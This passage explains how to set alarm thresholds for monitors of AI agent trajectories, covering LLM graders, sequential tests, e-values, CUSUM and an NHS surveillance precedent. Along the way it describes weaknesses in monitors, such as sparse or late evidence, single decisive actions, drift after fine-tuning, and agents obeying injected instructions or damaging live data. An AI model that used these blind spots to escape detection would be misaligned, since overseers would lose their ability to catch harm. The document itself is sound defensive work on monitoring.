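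*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested such extrapolation on language models. It used the ten highest values in a small test to forecast the highest probability that any of up to 90,000 prompts would draw out a given harmful response. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. That is useful for deciding whether a model is ready for release, but for an alarm budget, a tenfold error in the false positive rate means 50 flags a day or 5,000. Extrapolation can give the company a provisional threshold while it collects more data, but it can't replace the 60,000 trajectories.

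### Coarse scores and ties

A language model that gives trajectories whole-number scores from 1 to 10 can't rank them as finely as the monitor described so far. Suppose it gives a 10 to 1 in 1,000 harmless trajectories. If the company flags every 10, it gets 10,000 false flags a day, and if it sets the threshold above 10, it gets none. No threshold produces 500, so the company would be back to reading a random twentieth of its flags.

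Gao flags only scores strictly above the threshold, which preserves the guarantee but can prevent the monitor from raising any alarms. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing a trajectory while it runs, breaks ties at random.

A finer score is a better solution. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a scale from 1 to 10 did much better than a yes-or-no answer at low false positive rates. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), which studies models that compare the quality of answers, reports that going from 9 possible scores to 99 drastically reduced ties and generally improved accuracy. Averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each, also worked well. But some of the extra detail may be noise. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via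 Latent Information* (2025), models graded the same answer ten times, and at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the model's most frequent one.

### How well language models grade trajectories

Averaging the scores of several models also breaks ties, since the average can be a fraction. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety risks, tested this and other ways to use language models as monitors. Apollo took real coding sessions and had a language model insert a failure into each. The failures consisted of exposed passwords or keys, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions and broader security problems. Sixteen models then graded the resulting 2,904 trajectories from 1, for no issue, to 10, for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

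A more elaborate chain of models produced the reference grades. These models were given the failure that had been inserted, and they scored, reviewed and corrected each grade in several stages. The researchers adjusted the chain until it matched their own judgment in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand. They acknowledge that the design is circular, because a model does well by agreeing with other models. "Calibration" in this study means agreement with the reference grades, not a known false positive rate.

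The best single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the trajectories with a correlation of 0.90 to the reference, where 1 would mean an identical order. Adding OpenAI's GPT-5.5 raised the correlation to 0.91, and adding Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. These gains are upper bounds, because the researchers chose the best combinations on the same data they used to measure them. Averaging different models consistently beat running one model several times. Repeated runs cancel a model's random errors but not its systematic errors, such as grading too leniently.

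Different models can make similar errors too. Errors were correlated at up to 0.78 for some pairs of Claude models and at 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the reference. A company that treats the judgments of two such models as independent will overestimate the evidence against a trajectory. The best combinations all included models from different developers.

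A threshold chosen for one grading model may not suit another. In one trajectory, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline and made changes to live data that were hard to reverse. The reference grade was 8, GPT-5.5 gave 7 and Opus 4.8 gave 5. In another, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. The reference grade was 2, but GPT-5.5 again gave 7, while Opus 4.8 gave 3. At a threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would flag both trajectories and Opus 4.8 would flag neither.

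The company can't use the study to set its own threshold. Only 45 trajectories had a reference grade of 10, and the failures were artificial. Even if all 2,904 trajectories had been harmless and a monitor had flagged none of them, the rule of three would only give an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on its false positive rate. Cost is another obstacle, because the three-model combination cost $0.89 per trajectory, which would come to $8.9 million a day for all of the company's traffic.

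### Bad trajectories in the calibration set

The calibration set should contain only harmless trajectories, but the company may not have read them all. This hardly matters if only one trajectory in a million is bad, because a random sample of 60,000 then has only a 6% chance of containing one. But the company doesn't know what fraction of trajectories contain misbehavior it fails to detect, and it would have to audit unflagged trajectories to estimate that.

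If 1 in 1,000 trajectories were actually bad, the sample would contain about 60 of them. A threshold at the sample's top score would be at least as high as all 60 of their scores, so a new bad trajectory would have at most a 1 in 61 chance of crossing it. The monitor would look excellent because it would raise very few false flags, but it would miss almost all bad trajectories.

Only the highest scores affect the threshold, so reviewers can read the top few hundred trajectories and remove the harmful ones. They have to be careful not to remove harmless trajectories that look odd. If they wrongly discard the three highest-scoring harmless trajectories, the threshold drops to the fourth-highest harmless score, and the expected false positive rate quadruples.

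### When the scores shift

A threshold calibrated on past traffic can produce too many false alarms when the traffic changes. In one of Gao's tests, monitors were used to predict whether an agent would carry out an attacker's instructions hidden in some tool results. Gao set the thresholds on 100 harmless cases so that false alarms would affect at most 10% of cases. On new tasks, they affected 14 or 15 of 75 cases (19% to 20%). If the old and new cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a result this bad would have been about 1 in 600. The calibration set was large enough for the 10% target, but the new tasks were different from the ones in it.

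Changes to the model can have a similar effect. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained small monitors on the internal activity of two open-weight models, then updated the models without changing the monitors. After quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, the monitors' AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. After fine-tuning, a round of further training, it fell that much in at least 43%. Across all updates, the monitor for harmful requests lost a median of 10 percentage points of recall at a false positive rate of 1%. Mapping the new internal activity back onto the old fixed all 111 failures on which Duan needed to try it, without any new labels. But 1% is 200 times the false positive rate that the company can tolerate, so it should still recalibrate after every fine-tuning.

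Once a monitor is running, its daily number of flags is a useful check. Chance alone would rarely move the count more than about 45 from the expected 500. If it jumps to 900, either harmless trajectories have started to score higher or misbehavior has increased about two-hundredfold. Raising the threshold until the count returns to 500 would keep the reviewers' workload steady, but it could also hide a real surge, so they should read some of the new flags first. The count can't be used to detect lost recall, because only about two of the 500 flags are correct. The total would barely change if the monitor stopped catching any misbehavior.

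### Flags that come in clusters

The rule of three assumes that trajectories are independent, but agents often run the same job repeatedly. Suppose the company's 60,000 calibration trajectories come from 3,000 scheduled jobs, each run 20 times with nearly identical scores. The set then contains about as much information as 3,000 independent trajectories, and the bound is 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 false flags a day. Gao therefore counts repeated attempts at a task as one case. A company can do the same by sampling one trajectory per job, customer or prompt template. The bound then applies to jobs, however, and a job that runs thousands of times a day can still produce thousands of flags.

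Clusters also make the workload uneven. If false flags arrive in batches of 2,000 because a popular job has changed in a way that looks suspicious, an average of 500 a day means one batch every four days. Reviewers with capacity for 500 a day would have none to read on most days, then receive four times what they can handle. Grouping flags by prompt or tool and reading a few from each group would avoid most of this work, at the risk of missing a bad trajectory among harmless ones that resemble it.

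A monitor's false alarm rate can also be acceptable overall but too high for one group of tasks. In Gao's test with hidden instructions, a monitor that read only the visible record raised two false alarms at its stricter setting, both in tasks that used the messaging program Slack. That is 14% of the harmless Slack cases, compared with 3% overall. Two alarms are too few to prove that the monitor is worse on Slack. To guarantee the same limit for each of 50 tools, the company would need about 60,000 harmless trajectories per tool, or 3 million in all.

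## Sequential tests within one trajectory

A monitor that can stop an agent midway decides after every step whether to flag the trajectory, so it has more chances of a false positive than a monitor that decides once, after the trajectory is finished. Suppose a trajectory has 200 steps and the monitor flags 1 in 10,000 harmless steps. If the scores are independent, the monitor flags 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%, of harmless trajectories. The company that can review 500 flags a day would get about 198,000 false ones.

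Longer trajectories are more likely to be falsely flagged. With the same threshold per step, the monitor would flag 0.2% of harmless trajectories with 20 steps and 18% of those with 2,000. For a trajectory with 200 steps, a Bonferroni correction would divide the company's limit of 5 in 100,000 by 200 and allow one false flag in 4 million steps, which is stricter than necessary if false flags cluster within trajectories. Calibrating on the highest score in each harmless trajectory, as described earlier, accounts for length and clustering.

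But using only the highest score discards the rest of the record. With a threshold of 0.95, a trajectory with a single score of 0.96 gets flagged, while one with forty scores of 0.90 does not, even if the forty together are stronger evidence. The monitor can instead add up the evidence and test the total after each step, but an ordinary significance test is unsafe when repeated this way. A harmless trajectory's total drifts up and down by chance, and given enough steps it is certain to cross the 5% threshold.

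### Wald's test

Factory inspectors had the same problem when they tested items from a batch one by one and wanted to stop as soon as the result was clear. The standard solution comes from Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Wald's test compares how likely each observation is under two hypotheses, here that the trajectory is bad and that it is harmless. Suppose a monitor marks 10% of the steps in harmless trajectories as odd, and 25% of the steps in bad ones. A marked step is then 2.5 times as likely in a bad trajectory as in a harmless one, and an unmarked step is 0.83 times as likely (0.75/0.90).

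Multiplying these ratios gives the evidence so far. It is easier to add their logarithms:

L = log(ratio at step 1) + log(ratio at step 2) + … + log(ratio at step t)

Natural logarithms measure evidence in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the example, a step in a bad trajectory adds 0.09 nats on average.

The test has two boundaries. If α is the acceptable false positive rate and β the acceptable miss rate, the monitor flags the trajectory when L reaches log((1 − β)/α) and clears it when L falls to log(β/(1 − α)). It keeps reading while L is between the two. For α of 5 in 100,000 and β of 10%, it flags the trajectory at a likelihood ratio of 18,000 and clears it at about 0.1.

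The expected number of steps before a decision on a bad trajectory is approximately

((1 − β) × log((1 − β)/α) + β × log(β/(1 − α))) / D

where D is the average evidence per step, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If D is 0.1 nats, the answer is 86 steps. If harmless steps lower the total by 0.1 nats on average, the test clears a harmless trajectory after about 23. With normally distributed scores, a test that always waited for a fixed number of steps would need 134 to achieve the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. As *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) explains, the expression above is also a lower limit for every sequential test with those error rates.

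The formula is approximate because L usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. *Wald-Kernel* (2015) states the underlying assumption that any single observation contributes little compared with the distance to the boundaries. This is reasonable when testing light bulbs from a production line, but a single command from an agent can provide almost all the evidence.

The lower boundary is a bigger problem. The quality of a batch of light bulbs doesn't change during inspection, but an agent that behaves well for 23 steps may still delete a database at step 150. A company that stopped monitoring a trajectory once the test had cleared it would miss this. It has to drop the lower boundary and keep monitoring until the agent finishes, so it also needs a guarantee that holds for a trajectory of any length.

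### E-values and Ville's inequality

E-values provide such a guarantee. They are measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 when nothing is wrong. An e-process is a series of e-values, one for each step, that keeps this property no matter when someone decides to stop. *Betting on Bets* (2026) describes the usual interpretation, in which the evidence is a skeptic's wealth in a betting game. The skeptic starts with $1 and bets at every step that the agent is not harmless. The odds are fair, so the skeptic can't expect to gain if the agent is harmless.

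Wald's ratios are bets of this kind. In the example, a marked step multiplies the skeptic's wealth by 2.5 and an unmarked one by 0.83. A harmless trajectory has 10% marked steps, so the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.83, which is 1. In a bad trajectory, the wealth tends to grow.

Suppose the skeptic quits as soon as the wealth reaches $20,000. If this happened in more than 1 in 20,000 harmless trajectories, the average wealth at the end would be more than $1, which is impossible at fair odds. In general, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α in a harmless trajectory is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) describes it as an extension of Markov's inequality, which gives the same bound for a single moment chosen in advance.

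The word "ever" makes the inequality useful for monitoring. The company can check after every step, without knowing how many steps there will be, and still flag no more than a share α of harmless trajectories. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that the bound holds regardless of when or why monitoring stops. So an engineer who finds the evidence at step 50 worrying but inconclusive can let the agent run for another 20 steps and look again, whereas with an ordinary p-value the second look would be an extra test.

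Ville's inequality can make a test stricter than necessary. If the wealth always jumps to at least 30 when it crosses 20, a threshold of 20 has a false positive rate of at most 1 in 30, but the inequality gives a bound of 1 in 20. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces the inequality with an exact equation for any fixed number of steps.

A more serious risk is that the odds aren't fair. They are fair only if each multiplier averages at most 1 in harmless trajectories, given everything that has already happened. Suppose an agent works in a folder called "exploits", a name three times as common in bad trajectories as in harmless ones. A monitor that treats the steps as independent counts the name again at every step, though it is only one piece of evidence. After ten steps, the evidence appears to be 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, and the monitor flags the trajectory.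 Ville's inequality doesn't apply, because the name is already known after the first step, so its multiplier at each later step is always 3.

### E-valuator

Nobody knows the true odds for agents, so they have to be estimated. E-valuator (Sadhuka et al.) estimates them and turns the scores from any monitor into a running test. The null hypothesis is that the agent will complete its task correctly, so a false positive is a flag on a run that would have succeeded.

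After each step, a simple classifier (logistic regression in most of the tests) reads all the scores so far and estimates g, the probability of success. There is a separate classifier for each step number. If q is the share of successful runs in the calibration data, the estimated evidence of failure is

M = ((1 − g)/g) × (q/(1 − q))

The first factor is the odds of failure given the scores, and the second divides out the odds of failure before the run began. If the estimates were perfect, M would be an e-process, and in failed runs its logarithm would grow on average at least as fast as that of any other e-process.

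Because the estimates are imperfect, 1/α isn't a safe threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore train the classifiers on half of the calibration data and use the other half to set the threshold. They record the highest value of M in each successful run and choose a threshold that few of these values exceed. The guarantee comes from this calibration, as it would for any other score, and betting theory is used only to construct a good score.

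They tested e-valuator on six sets of mathematics and general knowledge questions with three agents: two that use tools, and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The underlying monitors were weak, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.70. The results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, had a target false positive rate of 40%:

| Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
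| Raw scores | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated evidence, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Raw scores, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

The first two methods exceeded the target, the second only slightly. Of the two that met it, e-valuator caught more than twice as many failures. Part of its advantage may come from using more of the permitted false positives, 31% compared with 12%. Tied scores may also have made the calibrated threshold on raw scores too strict, since the monitor on this task output its probabilities as text. Comparing the methods at equal false positive rates would show how much the accumulated evidence contributed.

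E-valuator also stopped failing runs earlier. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it took 5.5 steps on average to stop one at a target of 30%, while every alternative took at least 6.8. But many of these flags came right after the first step, before evidence could accumulate.

Sadhuka and colleagues also explain why a stopping threshold can be unsafe even when the monitor's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a monitor correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. A rule that stops every run with a chance below 1% would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because successes are rare and the low-scoring group is so large that it contains about half of them.

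### A single threshold

Schirmer and colleagues asked whether all this machinery is necessary. Their monitor flags a trajectory the first time a step's score crosses one fixed threshold. They set the threshold by conformal risk control, which picks the loosest one that satisfies

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target

where n is the number of harmless trajectories in the calibration set and k is the number that would be flagged at some point. With 199 harmless trajectories and a target of 5%, k can be at most 9. This limit holds on average, like that of conformal p-values. A stricter version uses an upper confidence bound on the false positive rate to make the limit hold for nearly every calibration set.

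They compared both single thresholds with e-valuator on the same scores. On MATH, they monitored solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and by a small Mistral model, which solved 26%. The stricter single threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated e-valuator. E-valuator with the threshold 1/α had the highest recall at low target false positive rates, but with the Mistral model it exceeded the targets of 5% and 10%. The single thresholds raised alarms about halfway through the solution, and e-valuator much later.

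The difference in speed is hard to interpret because Schirmer and colleagues average the delay over only the wrong solutions that each method catches. A method that also catches difficult cases near the end will look slower, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones. But on MATH, the stricter single threshold was faster than the calibrated e-valuator at about the same recall, so this effect probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

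On harmful text, the results depended on the scores. For FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges, the researchers used scores from a small model trained to recognize harm from partial answers. The single thresholds had the highest recall, close to 100%. For longer conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, the scores came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier not trained on partial answers. Recall stayed below 80% for every method, and the calibrated e-valuator did best.

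This pattern may explain why the two papers disagree. Combining scores recovers information lost with a single threshold when individual scores are weak and noisy, as in most of Sadhuka and colleagues' tests, but it adds little and may cause delay when one score is enough to recognize a failure. Neither paper tests this explanation directly. Better scores helped more than better rules for using them. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the scores from a specialized grading model with the Mistral model's own confidence in its words, recall at a target near 30% fell from over 90% to about 50%, whichever rule they used.

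Conformal risk control can limit misses instead of false positives if it is calibrated on bad trajectories. When misbehavior is rare, this would produce more false alarms than reviewers could handle. The toy monitor from the budget calculations, whose average scores for harmless and bad trajectories are 3 standard deviations apart, would have to flag about 4% of harmless trajectories, or 430,000 a day, to catch 90% of bad ones.

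### From 5% to 5 in 100,000

Schirmer and colleagues used targets between 5% and 50%, and the results that Sadhuka and colleagues discuss in detail are for targets of 30% to 50%. A false positive rate of 5% is acceptable when a false alarm leads to a repeated attempt at a math problem, but the company's limit is a thousand times stricter.

With an exact e-process, tightening the false-alarm target from 5% to 5 in 100,000 raises the evidence needed from 3.0 nats (20 to 1) to 9.9 nats (20,000 to 1). If each step of a bad trajectory adds 0.1 nats on average, reaching the threshold takes about 30 steps in the first case and 99 in the second. Adding up evidence therefore helps meet the stricter target only in long trajectories with misbehavior throughout. A bad trajectory with 40 steps would accumulate only about 4 nats, or 55 to 1. At a base rate of one in a million, even evidence of 20,000 to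 1 leaves only a 1 in 51 chance that the trajectory is bad.

Estimating the evidence is harder still. With E-valuator's way of dividing the permitted error, the company would need about 271,000 harmless trajectories just to set the threshold at its limit. The classifiers also need bad trajectories to learn from. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred labeled runs were enough, but failures were common in their data. If the company catches two bad trajectories a day, collecting 100 takes about seven weeks, and all 100 will be kinds its current monitor already recognizes. It could add artificial examples, but these might differ from real misbehavior.

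*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most realistic test of betting on long agent runs. A small coding agent worked on 300 real software bugs, for up to 500 steps each. The monitor used simple rules about repeated failed actions, tool errors, and editing and testing activity. At each step, a betting formula turned whether or not the rules fired into evidence. The study used 180 of the runs to learn the rules. On the other 120, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, and the agent used about a third fewer tokens.

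The false positive rate was therefore 13.6%, although the betting threshold was set for 1%. This is consistent with the theory, which allows a further error for successful runs in which the rules fire unusually often, and Chen and colleagues set that allowance at 10%. With only 22 successes, the true rate could also be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. The 10% allowance alone is 2,000 times the company's limit.

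Their formula also shows how slowly evidence can build up. Each step on which the rules fire adds 0.063 nats, and each step on which they don't removes 0.264, which cancels about four steps on which they do. Even if the rules fire at every step, the evidence takes 73 steps to reach 100 to 1. With a target of 5 in 100,000, the same method would take about 113 steps.

### When the evidence arrives late

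In most bad trajectories, only some turns look bad. In *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026), three language models read failed conversations and agent runs and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. Across five datasets, only 5% to 11% of turns were highly relevant, and on average the first of these came 59% to 84% of the way through. People who checked 50 of the records found the same pattern. The study is about failed tasks. The raters also knew how each run had ended, so the evidence might be even harder for a monitor to recognize as it arrives.

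In AppWorld, where agents use the interfaces of simulated apps, 11% of turns were highly relevant, and the first came after 63% of the run. In a 200-step trajectory, that would mean about 23 informative steps, starting around step 126. A skeptic who bets from the beginning loses money while the agent behaves well. If the loss is 0.1 nats per step, the total would be about 12.5 nats below zero by step 126, and the 23 informative steps would have to supply 22.4 nats instead of 9.9, or almost 1 nat each.

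It is better for the skeptic to divide the dollar into 200 equal parts and start betting with a new part at each step. The combined wealth is still an e-process, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. Whichever step the misbehavior begins at, one part has lost nothing so far. But that part is worth only half a cent, so it must grow 4 million times to reach $20,000. This takes 15.2 nats, or 0.66 per informative step. The factor of 4 million is the same one that came from dividing the limit among 200 separate checks, so not knowing when misbehavior starts is as costly as testing every step separately. (CUSUM, a method for detecting changes, deals with an unknown start by resetting the total to zero whenever it would go negative.)

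### One decisive action

Sometimes a single action provides all the useful evidence. An agent may work normally for 139 steps and then delete a production database at step 140. The earlier steps contain no evidence, and later ones come too late to prevent the damage. The monitor has to check that action before it runs, and the action's score has to cross the threshold by itself. A sequential test can't make up for a weak score here, and averaging across steps may dilute a strong one.

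A simple model illustrates the difference. Suppose a trajectory has 200 steps, and the scores of harmless steps are independent and normally distributed. One rule flags the trajectory if any single score exceeds a threshold. The other flags it if the sum of any 25 consecutive scores exceeds a different threshold. Each threshold allows one false flag in 4 million checks, so each rule falsely flags at most 5 in 100,000 harmless trajectories.

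| Misbehavior | Recall, single score | Recall, sum of 25 scores |
|---|---|---|
| One action, 6 standard deviations above the harmless average | 83% | under 1% |
| 25 actions in a row, each 1 standard deviation above | under 1% | 49% |

Each rule detects very little of the kind of misbehavior the other is designed to catch. If the company runs both and gives each half of the permitted false positives, recall is still 80% for the single action and 44% for the series. Splitting the false positives this way reduces recall only a little, because halving an already tiny false positive rate raises the threshold only slightly.

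The best way to split the budget between the two rules depends on how often real misbehavior is a single action rather than a series of them, and published tests of sequential monitors provide little information about that. Sadhuka and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested whether agents fail at tasks, and Schirmer and colleagues tested for wrong solutions and harmful text. Sadhuka and colleagues mention unsafe trajectories only as a possible future use. Bad cases were common enough in all these tests to collect dozens of them, but the company's reviewers might need months to find enough real ones to compare the two rules.

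## Detecting a change across many trajectories

Some misbehavior leaves traces too weak to justify reading any single trajectory. Suppose the company's monitor also produces weak flags, which mark 1% of harmless trajectories and 20% of bad ones. A weak flag raises the odds that a trajectory is bad 20-fold, but at a base rate of one in a million, the chance is still about 1 in 50,000. The company gets about 100,000 weak flags a day, 200 times its alarm budget, so it can't send them to reviewers.

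It can still count them. Take a customer whose agents produce 100 trajectories a day and one weak flag a day on average. After a faulty update, about five of the customer's trajectories go bad each day, and the average rises to two flags. About half of these flags are correct, so anyone who read them would soon find the problem. But the company has 100,000 customers of this size, and even a customer whose agents haven't changed gets two or more flags on about a quarter of days. The company needs a way to tell which streams have really changed. (A stream is the series of daily flag counts for one group of trajectories, such as those of a customer, a tool or a model version.)

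### Page's running total

Factories faced the same problem with defective goods. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace the solutions back to Walter Shewhart's control charts of the 1920s, which raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits. Such charts are simple but slow to reveal small changes, because they ignore earlier measurements. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total, now called CUSUM (cumulative sum).

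Like Wald's test, CUSUM adds up log likelihood ratios. It compares the normal rate of flags, λ₀, with a higher rate that the company wants to detect, λ₁. If flags arrive independently, so that the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, a day with x flags gets the score

x × log(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

For a rise from one flag a day to two, the score is 0.693x − 1. The company keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each day it adds the new score, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and raises an alarm if the total has reached a threshold b. In the example below, the customer's rate doubles on day 4.

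| Day | Flags | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.39 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | +1.08 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.31 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 2 | +0.39 | 1.16 |
| 7 | 4 | +1.77 | 2.93 |
| 8 | 2 | +0.39 | 3.32 |

On day 3 the total would have been −0.61 without the reset. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that the reset lets a chart detect a decline quickly even after a series of good results. Without it, 100 normal days would take the customer's total to about −31, and the extra flags would then take about 80 days to bring it back to zero.

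The company chooses the higher rate, and the actual change may be larger or smaller. The total tends to rise only if flags average more than 1.44 a day. At five flags a day, it grows by about 2.5 a day, and an alarm comes quickly. At 1.3, it still tends to fall, and only a chance run of busy days will set off the alarm. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when agents should stop reusing stored shortcuts, notes that earlier analyses of a badly tuned CUSUM mostly assume the total rises after the change. A company that cares about smaller increases can run a second CUSUM tuned to them.

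### Run length and delay

A change detector's average run length is the mean time until it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Its detection delay is the mean time from the start of the misbehavior to the alarm. A higher threshold lengthens both.

A CUSUM with threshold b has an average run length of at least e^b, so a threshold of log 1,000, or 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms on a stream. Once the customer's flags have doubled, each day adds an average of 2 × 0.693 − 1 = 0.386 nats of evidence, so the total takes about 6.9/0.386 = 18 days to reach the threshold. By then the customer's agents will have produced about 95 bad trajectories.

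Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as the required run length grows, if the observations are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known. In the worst case, the change comes at the least favorable moment after the least favorable history. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, under the same conditions, no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay, whatever that run length is. When Halme and Koivunen simulated four detectors with the same run length, CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but the others were faster when the change came later.

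### The price of watching many streams

The company reserved 50 reviews a day for change alarms, which is enough to check one false alarm a day. With 1,000 customers, each customer's stream can therefore raise a false alarm once every 1,000 days, but each stream needs a longer run length as the number of streams grows. The company would have a million streams if it counted ten kinds of weak flag separately for each of its 100,000 customers. The table assumes that each stream averages one flag a day and that the rate doubles in one stream.

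| Streams | Threshold, log of the number of streams | Approximate delay | Delay with a finely tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 18 days | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 30 days | 24 days |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 36 days | 30 days |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the number of streams, so monitoring a thousand times as many streams only doubles the approximate delay. Each tenfold increase adds about six days.

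The last column is shorter because e^b is a conservative guarantee. With a threshold of 6.9, independent flags would raise a false alarm only about once in 8,300 days. The company could use simulations to find the lower threshold, about 4.8, that gives a run length of 1,000 days.

Combining customers into fewer streams slows detection if the change affects only one of them. In a pool of 100 customers, a doubling for one customer raises the average from 100 flags a day to 101, which provides only 0.005 nats of evidence a day. With 1,000 such pools, detection would take nearly four years, compared with 30 days if the company watched all 100,000 customers separately. Combining customers does help when a change affects everyone slightly. If a new model raises every customer's flags by 1%, the change won't show up in any single customer's stream, but the company's total rises from 100,000 a day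 to 101,000, which provides 5 nats in one day. The company should therefore watch its overall total and each model version as well as individual customers. There are too few of these extra streams to affect the threshold much.

Halme and Koivunen found a similar pattern when they compared six detectors on 100 streams. Some detected the change fastest when it affected very few streams, and others when it affected most of them.

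### Methods that assume less

The calculations so far assume that flags arrive independently. Suppose instead that harmless flags come in pairs, perhaps because agents retry a failed task, but still average one a day. A stream with a threshold of 6.9 would then raise a false alarm about once a year instead of once in 23 years.

One way to rely less on such assumptions starts from the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, an alternative to CUSUM. Here the skeptic who bets that something is wrong adds a dollar to the stake every day, and the total is then multiplied by that day's likelihood ratio. If nothing has changed, the bets neither gain nor lose on average, so the expected wealth after n days is n dollars. The skeptic therefore needs at least 1,000 days on average to reach $1,000, which gives the same run length guarantee as a CUSUM threshold of log 1,000.

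This argument works for any bet that is fair or unfavorable when nothing has changed. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) turned it into a general method that replaces likelihood ratios with e-values. In the example, the skeptic could multiply the stake by 0.3 + 0.7x on a day with x flags. The multiplier averages at most 1 as long as the expected count is at most one, whatever happened on earlier days and whether the flags arrive singly or in pairs. If the flags do follow a Poisson distribution, this bet gains 0.31 nats a day after the flag rate doubles, compared with 0.386 for the likelihood ratio. With 1,000 streams, the delay would be about 22 days instead of 18, a modest increase for a bet that doesn't need the Poisson assumption.

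The run length guarantee applies to each stream and doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false; limiting that share requires false discovery control. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that if nothing has changed, the first alarm will be false however long it takes to arrive.

Conformal test martingales don't need a normal rate. They give each new trajectory a conformal p-value by comparing its score with earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every p-value is equally likely, and a skeptic who bets on unusually small ones can't expect to gain. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses such bets to decide when a model needs retraining. In one of its tests, the skeptic's wealth began to rise sharply soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰ times the initial stake.

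Such a result is strong evidence that the data changed, but it doesn't show that the change was harmful. The skeptic's wealth would also grow large if a customer started giving agents a new kind of work. *WATCH* (2025) addresses this by reweighting the comparison to allow for mild shifts in the inputs.

### Two hundred thousand streams in English hospitals

The best documented precedent for monitoring this many streams is a system that England's National Health Service (NHS) developed after two scandals. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery in the 1980s and 1990s. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered more than 200 patients between 1975 and 1998, and police caught him only because he badly forged a will.

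In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a version of Wald's test to the old records of the Bristol and Shipman cases. The test could have raised an alarm in Bristol once the national register of heart surgery for 1991 was published. For Shipman, it could have raised one in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the baseline used to judge his patients' death rate. A different baseline could therefore have delayed the alarm by 12 years, far more time than any refinement of the test could save.

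From 2007 the hospital regulator used CUSUM to look for unusual numbers of deaths. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that covered about 1,200 patient groups in each of 160 hospital trusts (organizations that run one or more hospitals), so it could have run about 200,000 CUSUMs at a time. The system converted the CUSUM totals to p-values and used a threshold of 0.001. If all 200,000 CUSUMs had run separately, about 200 would have been beyond that threshold by chance at any moment. The system raised only about 30 alerts a quarter, probably in part because it merged groups with few patients.

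Of 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, the regulator took up 42 with the trusts after checking for errors in the records and differences in the patients treated. Alerts about the Mid Staffordshire trust began in mid-2007. The trust repeatedly attributed them to the way it coded its records, and an investigation started only in March 2008. The investigation found sustained excess deaths and many organizational failures.

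Imperial College London ran a similar system that checked 122 diagnoses and procedures every month. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports that it generated 860 alerts in nine and a half years, or about 90 a year. Its threshold allowed each stream a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in 12 months. With 154 trusts there would be about 19,000 streams, so chance alone should have produced about 19 alerts a year. If the statistical model was right, most alerts reflected a real difference, but that difference could have been in the records, the patients or the care.

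The regulator pursued 154 of the alerts sent between 2011 and 2013. In 69% of these cases the trust found care it could improve, and in 25% it thought failings might have affected patients. In 14% it found only coding errors. These figures may exaggerate how well the system worked, because reviewers looking for problems after an alert might find some in any hospital, and Cecil and colleagues had no comparison group of hospitals without alerts.

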